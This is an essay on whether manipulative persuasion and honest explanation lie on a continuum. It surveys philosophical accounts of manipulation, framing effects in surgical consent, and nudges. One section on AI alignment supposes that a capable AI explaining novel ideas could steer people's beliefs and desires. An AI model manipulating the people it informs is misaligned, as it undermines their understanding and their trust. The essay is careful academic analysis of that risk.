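# Does manipulative persuasion lie on a continuum with honest explanation?

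## What the question means

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from coercion, which works by force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which works by reasons. They agree much less about where it begins. Manipulation is especially hard to distinguish from honest explanation, because explaining something and manipulating with facts both require selecting, simplifying and ordering the facts. Much of the debate is about a medical case. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Both statements are true and each implies the other, yet patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival.

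McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% of those who read survival figures chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read the matching mortality figures. When they repeated the experiment on 150 students in Milan, they found a far wider gap, 81.3% against 20.0%. Students of medicine and statistics were affected too. The effect seems to have come partly from mistakes in arithmetic. The mortality version gave running totals for surgery (10 dead during treatment, 32 by one year, 66 by five), and some students added these up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato rewrote the figures so that readers could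 simply add them, the effect disappeared. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, points out that the effect is also weaker in real decisions than in imagined ones.

### The surgeon's options

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or does, whether honest or not. It includes nearly everything the surgeon might say to win consent. Explanation aims more narrowly to improve the listener's understanding. The surgeon is explaining when they say that 90 patients in 100 live and 10 die, describe what happens to people who decline the operation, and check that the patient has understood. If the surgeon then argues that the operation suits this patient best, and gives the reasons so that the patient can examine and reject them, the explanation becomes rational persuasion as well.

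Coercion changes the choice a person faces. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) contrasts a robber who demands "your money or your life" with a charity worker who tells the same woman what moral reasons she has to give. Both are open about wanting her money. The surgeon would coerce the patient by threatening to stop treating her altogether unless she signs. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, as the surgeon would by putting the survival rate at 99%.

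Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider objectionable. Its exact definition is part of the dispute, with rival accounts emphasizing trickery, pressure or a failure to engage the listener's reason. Some manipulation works without any false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes an example from the ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a physician lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the physician. The patient is intimidated and takes the drug, still unconvinced that it is the best course. The physician doesn't lie, and the pressure falls well short of a threat, but Faden, Beauchamp and King count the case as manipulation.

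Does telling a patient "90% survive" rather than "10% die" belong in the same category? Samuel Director argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that such wording doesn't spoil the patient's consent, partly because the two sentences are by definition logically equivalent. Gigerenzer defends the patient's reaction as sensible. Neither figure shows what happens without surgery, so the patient treats the surgeon's choice of words as a clue to whether surgery is the better option. The clue is fairly good. In experiments where people had to describe an option that was better than the alternative, 80–94% picked the survival wording, and fewer did when the option was worse. On this view, a surgeon who says "90% survive" is implicitly recommending surgery, and the patient understands that.

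Yeo is less forgiving in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, concluding that one-sided wording is presumptively wrong because doctors owe patients precise figures. Yeo relies on experiments by David Mandel, who asked subjects how they understood a figure such as "400 die" without any mention of survivors. About 64% took it to mean "at least 400" and only 30% took it as exact. When Mandel put the word "exactly" in front of the numbers, 73.3% of subjects chose the same way under both wordings. So a patient who hears only "90 survive" may think that survival could well be higher than the evidence allows. Yeo suggests that manipulation may be a better name for this than deception, since the doctor does not intend the false belief. The evidence is weaker than the argument requires, because other researchers failed to reproduce Mandel's finding. Yeo falls back on the claim that a reasonable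 suspicion of misleading patients is enough when the remedy is to add a word or two.

Some defenders of framing reply that the surgeon has to use one wording or the other, so choosing the more effective one is hardly manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who is bound to bump into people but is not thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The surgeon can also give both numbers, and Gigerenzer reports that framing effects then tend to vanish. That remedy may not work everywhere. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) describes an experiment that DeKay repeated in 2026 with 1,697 participants. In the repeat, a related effect persisted even when people saw complete descriptions, though they were choosing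 between gambles and sure outcomes.

### Three meanings of "continuum"

The claim that manipulation and explanation lie on a continuum can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest claim is that cases differ by degree, with clear cases at both ends. The philosopher Joel Feinberg placed ways of getting people to act along a "spectrum of force" from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation in between. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and hiding what one is doing. An act can have more or fewer of these features, each to a greater or lesser degree, so Cohen finds clear cases at both ends and no sharp boundary. The surgeon who gives both figures and the prospects without surgery is near one end.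 A surgeon who learns that the patient's father died after refusing an operation, and brings him up whenever the patient hesitates, is near the other. Leading with the survival rate falls somewhere between. The claim would gain support if people who knew all the relevant facts were shown a range of such cases and agreed about the ends but disagreed about the middle.

A much stronger claim is that any line between manipulation and explanation would misclassify too many cases to be useful. This does not follow from the milder claim, because a graded scale can have ends that a simple test tells apart. Noon and midnight are easy to distinguish, even though there is no exact minute at which day becomes night. A hospital could forbid false figures and threats to withhold care, and require surgeons to state both the survival and death rates, without settling whether "90% survive" is manipulation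 or explanation. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Stuart Armstrong writes that "there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation", but he grants in the same sentence that extreme manipulation is different.

The stronger claim would gain support if informed judges could not agree even about extreme cases, such as the surgeon with the dead father, or if a series of proposed tests all either passed flagrant manipulation or condemned ordinary teaching. A single test that handled the extremes with tolerable error would refute it. Even with such a test, a speaker who wants consent and knows the rules could search the permitted middle for whatever wording works best, so a boundary that serves well enough against clumsy surgeons may do little against a very skilled one.

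The remaining claim, which has little to do with degrees, is that the same message can be explanation or manipulation depending on the speaker's motive. Two surgeons may both say "90% survive", one to pass on a considered judgement and the other to fill an operating list. If this is right, a transcript alone can never show whether a surgeon is explaining or manipulating. That takes evidence of how each surgeon chooses their words: what they tell other patients, what they would have said if the operation had been a poor choice, and what they stand to gain.

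"Why" has to cover more than conscious intention, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Marcia Baron that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and need not be aware that she is doing this. On this view, a surgeon who has drifted over the years into whatever phrasing gets signatures could be manipulating patients, even if the surgeon sincerely believes it is plain speaking. Evidence of manipulation therefore need not include a confession.

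### Same sentence, two policies

Three terms help state the claim about motives. Behaviour space is the set of possible messages and actions, as an observer sees them, and two points in it are close if they look alike. A policy is a rule for choosing a message or action in each situation. Strategy space is the set of possible policies, together with the aims they serve.

Suppose Surgeon A wants patients to understand their prospects. She usually talks about survival when the operation is better than the alternative, and about deaths when it is worse. Surgeon B earns a fee for every operation and always talks about survival. Each tells a patient who would benefit from surgery that 90% of patients survive. The two surgeons are at the same point in behaviour space but far apart in strategy space. If the operation is a bad idea for the next patient, they will probably say different things.

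Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, give a short proof that bears on this. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener's choice, here that the operation beats the alternative. Let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent wordings. If the speaker is more likely to use "A" when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"),

which means that a rational listener should be more confident of C after hearing "A" than after hearing "B". Two sentences with the same logical content can therefore carry different information, because the listener learns which one the speaker picked. Sher and McKenzie conclude that there is nothing irrational in general about reacting differently to them.

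What a patient should infer from a surgeon's wording depends on the surgeon's policy for choosing it. In an invented example, Surgeon A says "90% survive" to 90% of patients who would do better with the operation and to 30% of those who would do worse, and says "10% die" to the rest. A patient who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should raise her confidence in the operation from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, if A says "90% survive", and lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, if A says "10% die". Surgeon B says "90% survive" to everyone, so hearing it from B should leave her at 50%. But she does not know which surgeon she has. If she mistakes B for A, she moves to 75% because she takes B's words as a good-faith recommendation. Her reasoning would be sound if the surgeon were A, and B's income depends on her reasoning this way.

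Two things are separable if some test can distinguish them, given stated information, with error rates low enough for the purpose. Nobody could separate A from B by their words in one conversation with one suitable patient. Suppose, though, that a hospital finds three patients for whom the operation was the worse option and looks up what each surgeon told them. B used the survival wording every time. A would do so with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, if her choices are independent. A rule that flags any surgeon with three out of three would catch every B and wrongly flag about one A in 37, which is probably accurate enough to justify a closer look but not to end a career. The test also works only if someone other than the surgeon knows which patients were unsuitable.

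Policies can also differ by degree. A surgeon falls between A and B if he believes the operation is best for the patient but picks the survival wording because it gets more signatures. His aim is close to A's, and his rule for choosing words is close to B's. He is the doctor in Yeo's paper, and most of the ethical argument is about him. Comparing policies instead of messages makes some pairs easier to tell apart, but it does not guarantee a sharp boundary.

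A human model is information inside an AI system that lets the system predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. The surgeon's equivalent is knowing that patients respond well to talk of survival. B exploits that knowledge, but A needs something like it too, because she has to anticipate how her patients will understand her. Having a model of the listener therefore doesn't prove bad intent. Some researchers have still proposed building AI systems without human models, partly to make manipulation harder.

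### Why AI alignment raised the question

The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people will need explanations from systems that know more than they do and won't want those systems to steer them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the most important use of very capable AI will be to work out true and unfamiliar things and explain them to people. He doubts that such a system could explain anything novel and unintuitive without caring whether its listeners understand it. But a system that cares about this chooses its words for their effect on people's minds, and because beliefs and desires are tangled together, what people want may change along with what they believe. Byrnes knows of no principled way to separate good counsel from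 manipulation that would solve his problem, and suspects that none exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. It adds that measures against manipulation would probably curtail some beneficial uses of AI, including in education.

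## What philosophers say makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the late 1970s, usually by proposing a definition and then hunting for a case that breaks it. A good definition should cover what Iago does to Othello in Shakespeare's play, where he drops hints and plants a handkerchief until Othello believes that his wife Desdemona has betrayed him. It should probably also cover guilt trips, sulking, peer pressure and a teenager's campaign of nagging for a new phone. And it should leave out ordinary teaching, honest advice and moral argument, including moral argument that stirs the feelings. No definition has managed all of this to general satisfaction. Robert Noggle, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in March 2026, sorts the attempts into a few rough families and finds trouble in each. (He is a party to the dispute,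 since he defends one of them.)

Jongepier and Klenk point out in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that the method relies on intuitions about cases, which may be peculiar to philosophers in rich Western societies. A case like Iago's, which hardly anyone would dispute, is therefore much better evidence against a definition than a case that divides people.

### Going around reason

Manipulation is not rational persuasion, but it hardly ever gets people to act without consulting their reason. A woman whose friend threatens to sulk can think about the sulking, weigh it against what she would rather do, and give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, among them guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement), and none bypasses deliberation completely. Subliminal advertising would bypass it if it worked as people imagine, with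 a cinema flashing "Drink Coke" too fast for anyone to notice and the audience going out to buy Coke.

The definition becomes too broad if we repair it in the obvious way, by counting any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. Joseph Raz has something like this in mind when he writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But few people would call the following influences manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking frighten people without necessarily telling them anything new. An appeal to the Golden Rule asks someone to imagine being on the receiving end. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the panel almost no evidence about what she is like on other days.

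Defenders can reply that emotions, such as fear of lung cancer, are often reasonable responses to the world, so an appeal to emotion need not bypass reason. That seems right, but they still need a way to tell reasonable emotional appeals from unreasonable ones, which is roughly what the definition was meant to provide. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein takes a middle course by asking whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflection. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, with a threshold that someone has to set.

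On a newer group of accounts, manipulators damage their target's reasoning rather than avoid it. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, and uses the person's own deliberation to do it. This fits Iago well, because his plan depends on Othello drawing conclusions from the handkerchief. But Renzo's account doesn't specify which kind of reasons count. Suppose a fundraiser exaggerates how much the neighbours gave, and a selfish man gives generously as a result. He has responded better to his moral reasons but worse to the evidence, so the account leaves it unclear whether the fundraiser manipulated him.

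Moti Gorin describes a case that is a problem for every version of this view. A politician who does not care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have accepted a true conclusion on good grounds, but Gorin thinks that she manipulated them anyway, because she used them purely as instruments.

This is a less clear example of manipulation than Iago. If the politician keeps her promises, the voters get what they had reason to want, and it isn't obvious that they have more to complain about than a jury that has heard a good argument from a lawyer who doesn't care about the case. They do have a complaint if they believed she would keep defending forests after it stopped winning votes, but that belief was false, and an account based on deception could explain what went wrong. The case does show that a committed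 environmentalist and an indifferent politician can give the same speech, with the same effect on the audience, while following policies that will lead them to act differently when the polls change.

### Hidden influence

Other definitions describe manipulation as influence the target doesn't see. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) sets out an early version by the political theorist Alan Ware. A manipulates B if (1) A changes what B chooses or values, or how B weighs the reasons, (2) A does this by restricting or structuring B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information, (3) B does not know or understand how A is affecting the choice, and (4) a moral agent in A's position would normally be responsible for the results. The third condition separates manipulation from open persuasion and open threats.

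Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the account that writers on online influence cite most often. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. They mention a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertising. If an advertiser did use it, a teenager would see an ordinary advertisement and not know why it had appeared at that moment. The account also explains why people feel played when they find out that they have been manipulated, whereas people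 who have been robbed at gunpoint feel angry but know why they handed over the money.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Someone can know what her mother is doing, still feel guilty, and come home for Christmas. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the manipulator is probably trying to hide the strategy and failing. They say that the attempt is what matters, although strictly speaking the manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. This reply may work for some guilt trips, but it doesn't work for a teenager who nags her parents for a phone. She has no strategy to hide, and her persistence is effective partly because her parents know it will continue. A defender of the hidden-influence view could call nagging a mild form of coercion, but would have to depart considerably from ordinary usage to save the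 theory.

Other philosophers say that manipulators hide their intentions, rather than the influence itself. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Noggle's counterexample is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. The advertisement is a famous example of political manipulation, yet its makers obviously wanted people to vote against Goldwater. Whitfield sometimes requires only "plausible deniability", but he does not say how plausible the denial has to be, or to whom.

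If secrecy alone made influence manipulative, a lot of good teaching would also count as manipulation. A physics teacher may arrange her examples so that a common mistake seems to work three times and then clearly fails. She doesn't announce the plan, and her pupils could not easily work it out. Susser and colleagues can say she isn't manipulating them, because their definition also requires exploiting a weakness, and they distinguish influences that exploit people's biases from influences that correct them. But the distinction between manipulation and explanation then depends mainly on that second requirement. Whether the teacher is exploiting her pupils' overconfidence or correcting it depends on what she intends them to believe by the end of the lesson.

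### Trickery

Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that to manipulate people is to exercise power over them deceptively and against their "putative will", meaning what they would otherwise have chosen. This definition fits lies and rhetorical tricks well. It fits the Daisy advertisement less well, because it is hard to point to anything deceptive in the ad's appeal to fear.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, keeps the idea of leading someone astray but extends it beyond belief. He imagines a manipulator adjusting three psychological levers (belief, desire and emotion) and argues that each has its own standards. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow the person's own judgement about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters most in the situation. Acting manipulatively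 means trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards, or fall further short than they already do.

This covers a wide range of behaviour. Someone who tempts a fasting man with food manipulates him, because they are trying to make him want food more than he wants to do what he thinks he should. In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is worried about layoffs at work. If Jack brings up the layoffs to make her anxious and easier to bully, he manipulates her by making something irrelevant seem important, even though everything he says is true and she already knew it.

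A footnote contains the most useful example for comparing manipulation with explanation. Two rivals are having dinner with the person they both want to impress. One is a chemist who tends to go on about work, which their companion finds tedious. The other mentions a new finding in the chemist's field, knowing that this will get him talking about work. The remark is accurate, and the chemist may be grateful to hear it. A colleague who made the same remark over lunch would be passing on information. On Noggle's account, the rival is manipulating the chemist because the rival means to distract him from what the rival thinks the chemist should be paying attention to at dinner.

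Noggle considers three possible sources for the standards of what a person ought to believe, want or attend to: the objective facts, the target's own opinion and the influencer's opinion. He doubts that anyone can formulate objective standards for relevance or for the right amount of anger, and he chooses the influencer's opinion for two reasons. First, this makes manipulation parallel to lying. A person who says something she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and a person who tries to mislead is acting manipulatively even if she happens to steer the target right. Second, a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it, and the only thing an influencer can always consult is her own view of what would be good for the other person.

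So "the very same activity" can be manipulation or honest counsel. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker thinks the listener is giving their suffering too little weight. It is manipulation if the speaker thinks their suffering is irrelevant to the decision and wants to cloud the listener's judgement. Noggle therefore rejects any list of inherently manipulative techniques. In terms of behaviour space and strategy space, he places the whole difference in strategy space.

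The drawback of Noggle's account is that sincerity becomes a complete defence against the charge of manipulation. A racist who stirs up racial fear that he believes is justified does not manipulate his audience, and an advertiser who really believes that a car will make its owner young and desirable does not manipulate customers. Noggle accepts both results. He says that the racist is guilty of racism, which may well be worse, and that calling him manipulative would be like calling a sincere flat-earther a liar. Werner (2024) objects that it must matter whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. Jason Hanna prefers to ask whether the state of mind the influencer tries to produce is objectively faulty, and Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point.

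An adviser with sincere but badly distorted views about what matters will always pass Noggle's test, but the advice still has real consequences for the listener, whether or not we call it manipulative. The test is also hard to apply to a message with many authors. A campaign advertisement may be the work of dozens of people who disagree about whether its argument is any good, and Noggle later conceded that it is unclear whose opinion should count.

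Keith Dowding, a political scientist, asks when persuasion is definitely free of manipulation and coercion. His answer, as Noggle summarises it, includes several tests of sincerity. The reasons a speaker gives must be the ones that convinced the speaker. The speaker must want to reach the truth or a real agreement, and must be willing to change their mind. The speaker must also feel any emotion they try to arouse, and for the same reason. A politician would fail if he feared that immigrants would one day vote for his opponents but talked to voters about crime.

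Gorin's politician fails to meet Dowding's conditions, and so, it seems, does a biology teacher who accepted evolution because of fossils but teaches it through antibiotic resistance, which her pupils find easier to follow. Dowding offers the conditions as enough to rule manipulation out and does not say that everyone who fails one is a manipulator, so the teacher's case does not refute the account. Still, adapting reasons to the listener is a large part of explaining anything, and Dowding's conditions cannot be used to show that it isn't manipulative.

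### Pressure

Trickery accounts have no good explanation of why open pressure is manipulative. When someone says "I'll be miserable all evening if you go", and means it, the listener gains a true belief and a good practical reason to stay home. Peer pressure often works the same way, since a teenager who refuses a cigarette may really lose her friends.

On the pressure account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that no one could reasonably be expected to resist. Faden, Beauchamp and King's case of the intimidated patient fits this account. So does the view of Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead tries to engineer their assent by pressing on whichever of their motives look manipulable. This family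 of accounts treats manipulation most plainly as a matter of degree, but its scale has nothing to do with how clear or accurate a message is, so a speaker could become much more deceptive without moving along it.

Not all manipulation is pressure, since Iago gets Othello to commit murder without any threat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, most of the philosophers in this group claimed only that pressure short of coercion is one way of manipulating. Even that claim needs some qualification, because an employer who offers double pay for Sunday shifts also makes refusal more costly, and most people would call this an ordinary offer. Joel Rudinow, in one of the first philosophical papers on the subject, dealt with such cases by requiring that the pressure play on a supposed weakness in the target.

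Rudinow's final definition therefore counts influence as manipulative if it works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Definitions of this kind cover the cases better than either half does alone, but they don't explain why both halves count as manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has "a foot in" both deception and coercion. Many manipulators do combine the two, for example by exaggerating how angry everyone will be. But it is easy to think of manipulation that uses only pressure or only misdirection.

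In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to find what trickery and pressure have in common. His "Mistake Account" says that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a mistaken state of mind, while pressure produces an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgement. The exhausted parent who buys the phone, for example, still thinks buying it is wrong.

Some parents do give in like that. Others decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to see what mistake they are making. Noggle can say that these parents weren't manipulated, or that they weren't thinking straight, but the first answer abandons one of the cases the theory set out to explain and the second needs evidence. Shlomo Cohen has published a challenge to the claim about akratic choice. The argument is still going on. In March, the *Journal of Practical Ethics*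 announced new papers by both men about manipulation on its *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) page.

### Not caring whether the reasons are good

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Michael Klenk (2022) proposes a different common factor. On this account, a manipulator chooses a method of influence because it works, and not because it reveals to the other person reasons for doing, thinking or feeling what the manipulator wants. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, doesn't care what the truth is. Similarly, a manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray, and may offer good reasons if they happen to be the most effective thing to say.

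This account handles several of the counterexamples to the other accounts. The nagging teenager, the guilt-tripping mother and Gorin's politician all seem to choose their methods for effect. Iago fits too, because although he is careful with his evidence, he cares only whether it works on Othello, not whether it is any good. Sincerity alone no longer clears the racist of manipulation, since he may believe that racial fear is justified and still choose his images for the panic they cause.

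The account also applies more easily to things that may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a website's users and keeps whatever gets more of them to buy, vote or stay. It could easily end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Since no one need have intended those tactics, philosophers who require intent must say that the algorithm either doesn't manipulate or does so only in a looser sense. Klenk's question can still be asked about the selection procedure, which picks notifications for their effect on users' behavior, regardless of whether they give users a good reason to come back.

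This account may condemn too much. The candidate in the interview suit chose it because suits work. A host who plays music to help shy guests relax isn't trying to reveal reasons for relaxing. Jongepier and Klenk raise a version of this problem themselves when they ask what to say about areas of life in which people have no duty to take such care. One answer is that influence there is manipulative but harmless, but then calling something "manipulative" is no longer much of a criticism. Another is that it isn't manipulation at all, which requires a theory of who owes whom this sort of care, and when. Doctors, teachers and advisers presumably owe it, so the account may be more useful for judging them than for judging party hosts.

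### Doubts that there is one definition

After nearly fifty years of counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulativeness has "combinatorial vagueness". The concept is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting deliberation and other features. None of these is necessary or sufficient, and no exact rule determines which combinations are enough.

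One of Rudinow's stories, which Noggle retells, makes this plausible. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. He climbs a water tower, lets the police talk him down, and comes back with an escort that recommends overnight observation. Smith has manipulated the police by making them believe that he might kill himself. He has apparently manipulated the admitting officer too, but she isn't fooled. He has arranged things so that she has to admit him. Noggle compares the two methods to a trick and a trap, and suspects that they may be different phenomena that share a name.

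Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, complains that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of the subject. He offers the cluster view, which appeared earlier as an example of a graded scale. He thinks a metaphor unites the cluster, in which to call an influence manipulative is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. Because many tactful and soothing remarks fit this metaphor to some extent, Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Ordinary conversation would hardly work without it. In common usage, by contrast, the word is nearly always an accusation.

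Others question whether anyone needs a definition. In his own 2025 book, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and says a rough definition is enough if it picks out the forms worth regulating. Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation, and then whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

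If Ackerman and Cohen are right, "continuum" is a slightly misleading word, because it implies a single dimension and these features can vary independently. Relentless, open nagging involves a lot of pressure and no secrecy, while a single well-timed advertisement might involve little pressure and a lot of secrecy. There may be no fact about which is more manipulative or further from honest explanation. There can still be clear cases, such as Iago, who has nearly all the features, and a textbook, which has hardly any.

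### What an observer would have to know

These definitions differ on what manipulation is, so an observer would need different evidence to detect it under each one, as set out below.

| Account | What the observer has to find out | Is it a matter of degree? | Can the verdict differ for two speakers with the same words and the same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | How the influence worked on the listener's thinking | Yes, if reason can be partly engaged | No, except in versions that require intent |
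| Hidden influence | What the listener noticed or could easily have noticed, and whether the influencer tried to hide it | Yes, as awareness is | Yes, if only one was trying to hide something |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | What the influencer thought the listener should believe, want and feel | In distance, though not in direction | Yes |
| Trickery, by objective standards | What the listener should in fact believe, want and feel, and what state the influencer was trying to produce | Yes | Yes, if they were aiming at different states |
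| Pressure | What refusal would cost the listener, and how hard this listener would find it to refuse | Yes | Only in versions that ask about good faith |
| Carelessness about reasons | Why the influencer chose this method over others | Possibly, where motives are mixed | Yes |
| Cluster of features | All of the above | Yes | Yes |

None of the accounts can be applied from the message alone. The pressure account comes closest, because a threat to sulk usually appears in the message, but applying it still requires knowing how much the listener minds the sulking. A transcript can still be good evidence. For example, an observer who reads that an adviser brought up layoffs during a conversation about holidays can make a reasonable guess at the purpose.

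Outcomes don't settle whether influence is manipulative either. Harm is a poor guide because manipulation can benefit its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man uses manipulative tactics to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner, and most people would feel that an honest method would have been better if one had been available. Loss of autonomy looks like a better guide, but its link to manipulation is disputed. Susser and colleagues regard it as the deepest harm that online manipulation does, while Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy should be tested rather than assumed. Klenk adds that manipulated behaviour needn't look different from other behaviour. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, making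 Othello's belief true, he could still have complained about how he came to hold it.

That leaves the process in the listener and the aims of the influencer. Researchers can study the process, at least on average, by changing a message and seeing who changes their mind. The aims are much harder to determine. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, one would have to know how much anger Smith thought the situation called for, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what he expected his words to do. Noggle calls the problem practically intractable with strangers, and recommends teaching people to examine their own consciences. That advice helps little when someone has to judge an influencer from outside and has no reason to trust its conscience.

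Accounts based on the speaker's aims offer a sharper boundary. Noggle thinks that ordinary moral practice distinguishes "fairly sharply" between a sincere appeal to sympathy and playing on someone's feelings. His theory explains this by whether the speaker is trying to move the listener towards what the speaker thinks is right for her or in the opposite direction. The boundary is less sharp in some cases, since a speaker may want a listener to be slightly more worried than the facts warrant, or may push her towards the truth on one question and away from it on another. Such a speaker is acting manipulatively by Noggle's definition, but only a little, and a friend who shared the speaker's concern might not think it worth mentioning.

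### Nudges and framing

The term "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for deliberate, non-coercive changes to the setting of a decision that are meant to help people choose better. Standard examples are nutrition labels, enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, and putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Philosophers disagree about which of these manipulate people and which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

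Susser and colleagues don't consider the labels manipulative, since the labels encourage people to slow down and think. They find the cafeteria plausibly manipulative because it influences diners without their awareness, using a bias in how they choose. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good. The labels may not be entirely innocent, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who prints calories on a packet has chosen to direct attention to health and away from taste.

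Suppose three cafeteria managers put salad at eye level. The first thinks most diners want to eat better and need reminding. The second makes the most money on salad and has no opinion about anyone's diet. The third knows the salad is past its best and wants to get rid of it. All three arrange their shelves the same way and, at first, sell the same amount of salad.

If manipulation means bypassing reason, either all three managers are manipulating their customers or none of them is, depending on how eye-level placement works. On the pressure account, none of them is, since the pizza is only a shelf away. By Noggle's 1996 standard, the first manager is offering a kind of counsel and the third is manipulating, but it is hard to call the second manipulative because he isn't trying to lead anyone astray. On Klenk's account, the second is clearly manipulating, and the first may be too, since she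 also chose the shelf for its effect and not because it shows anyone a reason to eat salad.

Under the hidden-influence account, a possible remedy is a sign that says "We put salad here so that you'll eat more of it". Diners who read the sign know about the influence and can take it into account. But if salad sales don't change, the sign shouldn't reassure someone who worries that the placement bypasses reason.

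The accounts differ over framing in a similar way. If patients treat a survival rate as the doctor's recommendation, as Gigerenzer thinks they do, they are reasoning, and the wording doesn't bypass their reasoning. If they react because they have added up the mortality figures wrongly, the wording works through an error. On a bypassing account, whether the same sentence counts as manipulation would then vary from patient to patient. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the doctor thinks that talking about survival will give the patient a more accurate sense of the risk or an overly optimistic one.

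Defenders of nudges, like defenders of framing, excuse them on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. Something has to be at eye level, and even a doctor who gives both rates has to give one of them first. But some bumping is also unavoidable on a crowded subway train, and that does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps his rival off. This example does not show that all deliberate framing is manipulative, however. The passenger wrongs his rival by making him late for a job interview, and he would have done nothing wrong if he had used the crush to steer someone away from a broken step.

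The political scientist William Riker defended a stronger version of the excuse. He described the chairman of a flying club who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the aircraft he preferred. Different voting orders would have produced different winners and no order was neutral, so Riker saw no reason why the chairman should act against his own interests. He made a similar argument about politicians who draw electoral boundaries to suit themselves. Noggle replies that some maps can be more legitimate than others even if none is uniquely correct, and that a map drawn to shut out a group of voters is worse than one that represents them roughly in proportion to their numbers. The same reply applies to the cafeteria. The managers could decide where to put the salad by tossing a coin, asking the diners or looking up the profit margins, and these would be different policies even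 when all three put it at eye level.

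## Why telling the truth does not rule out manipulation

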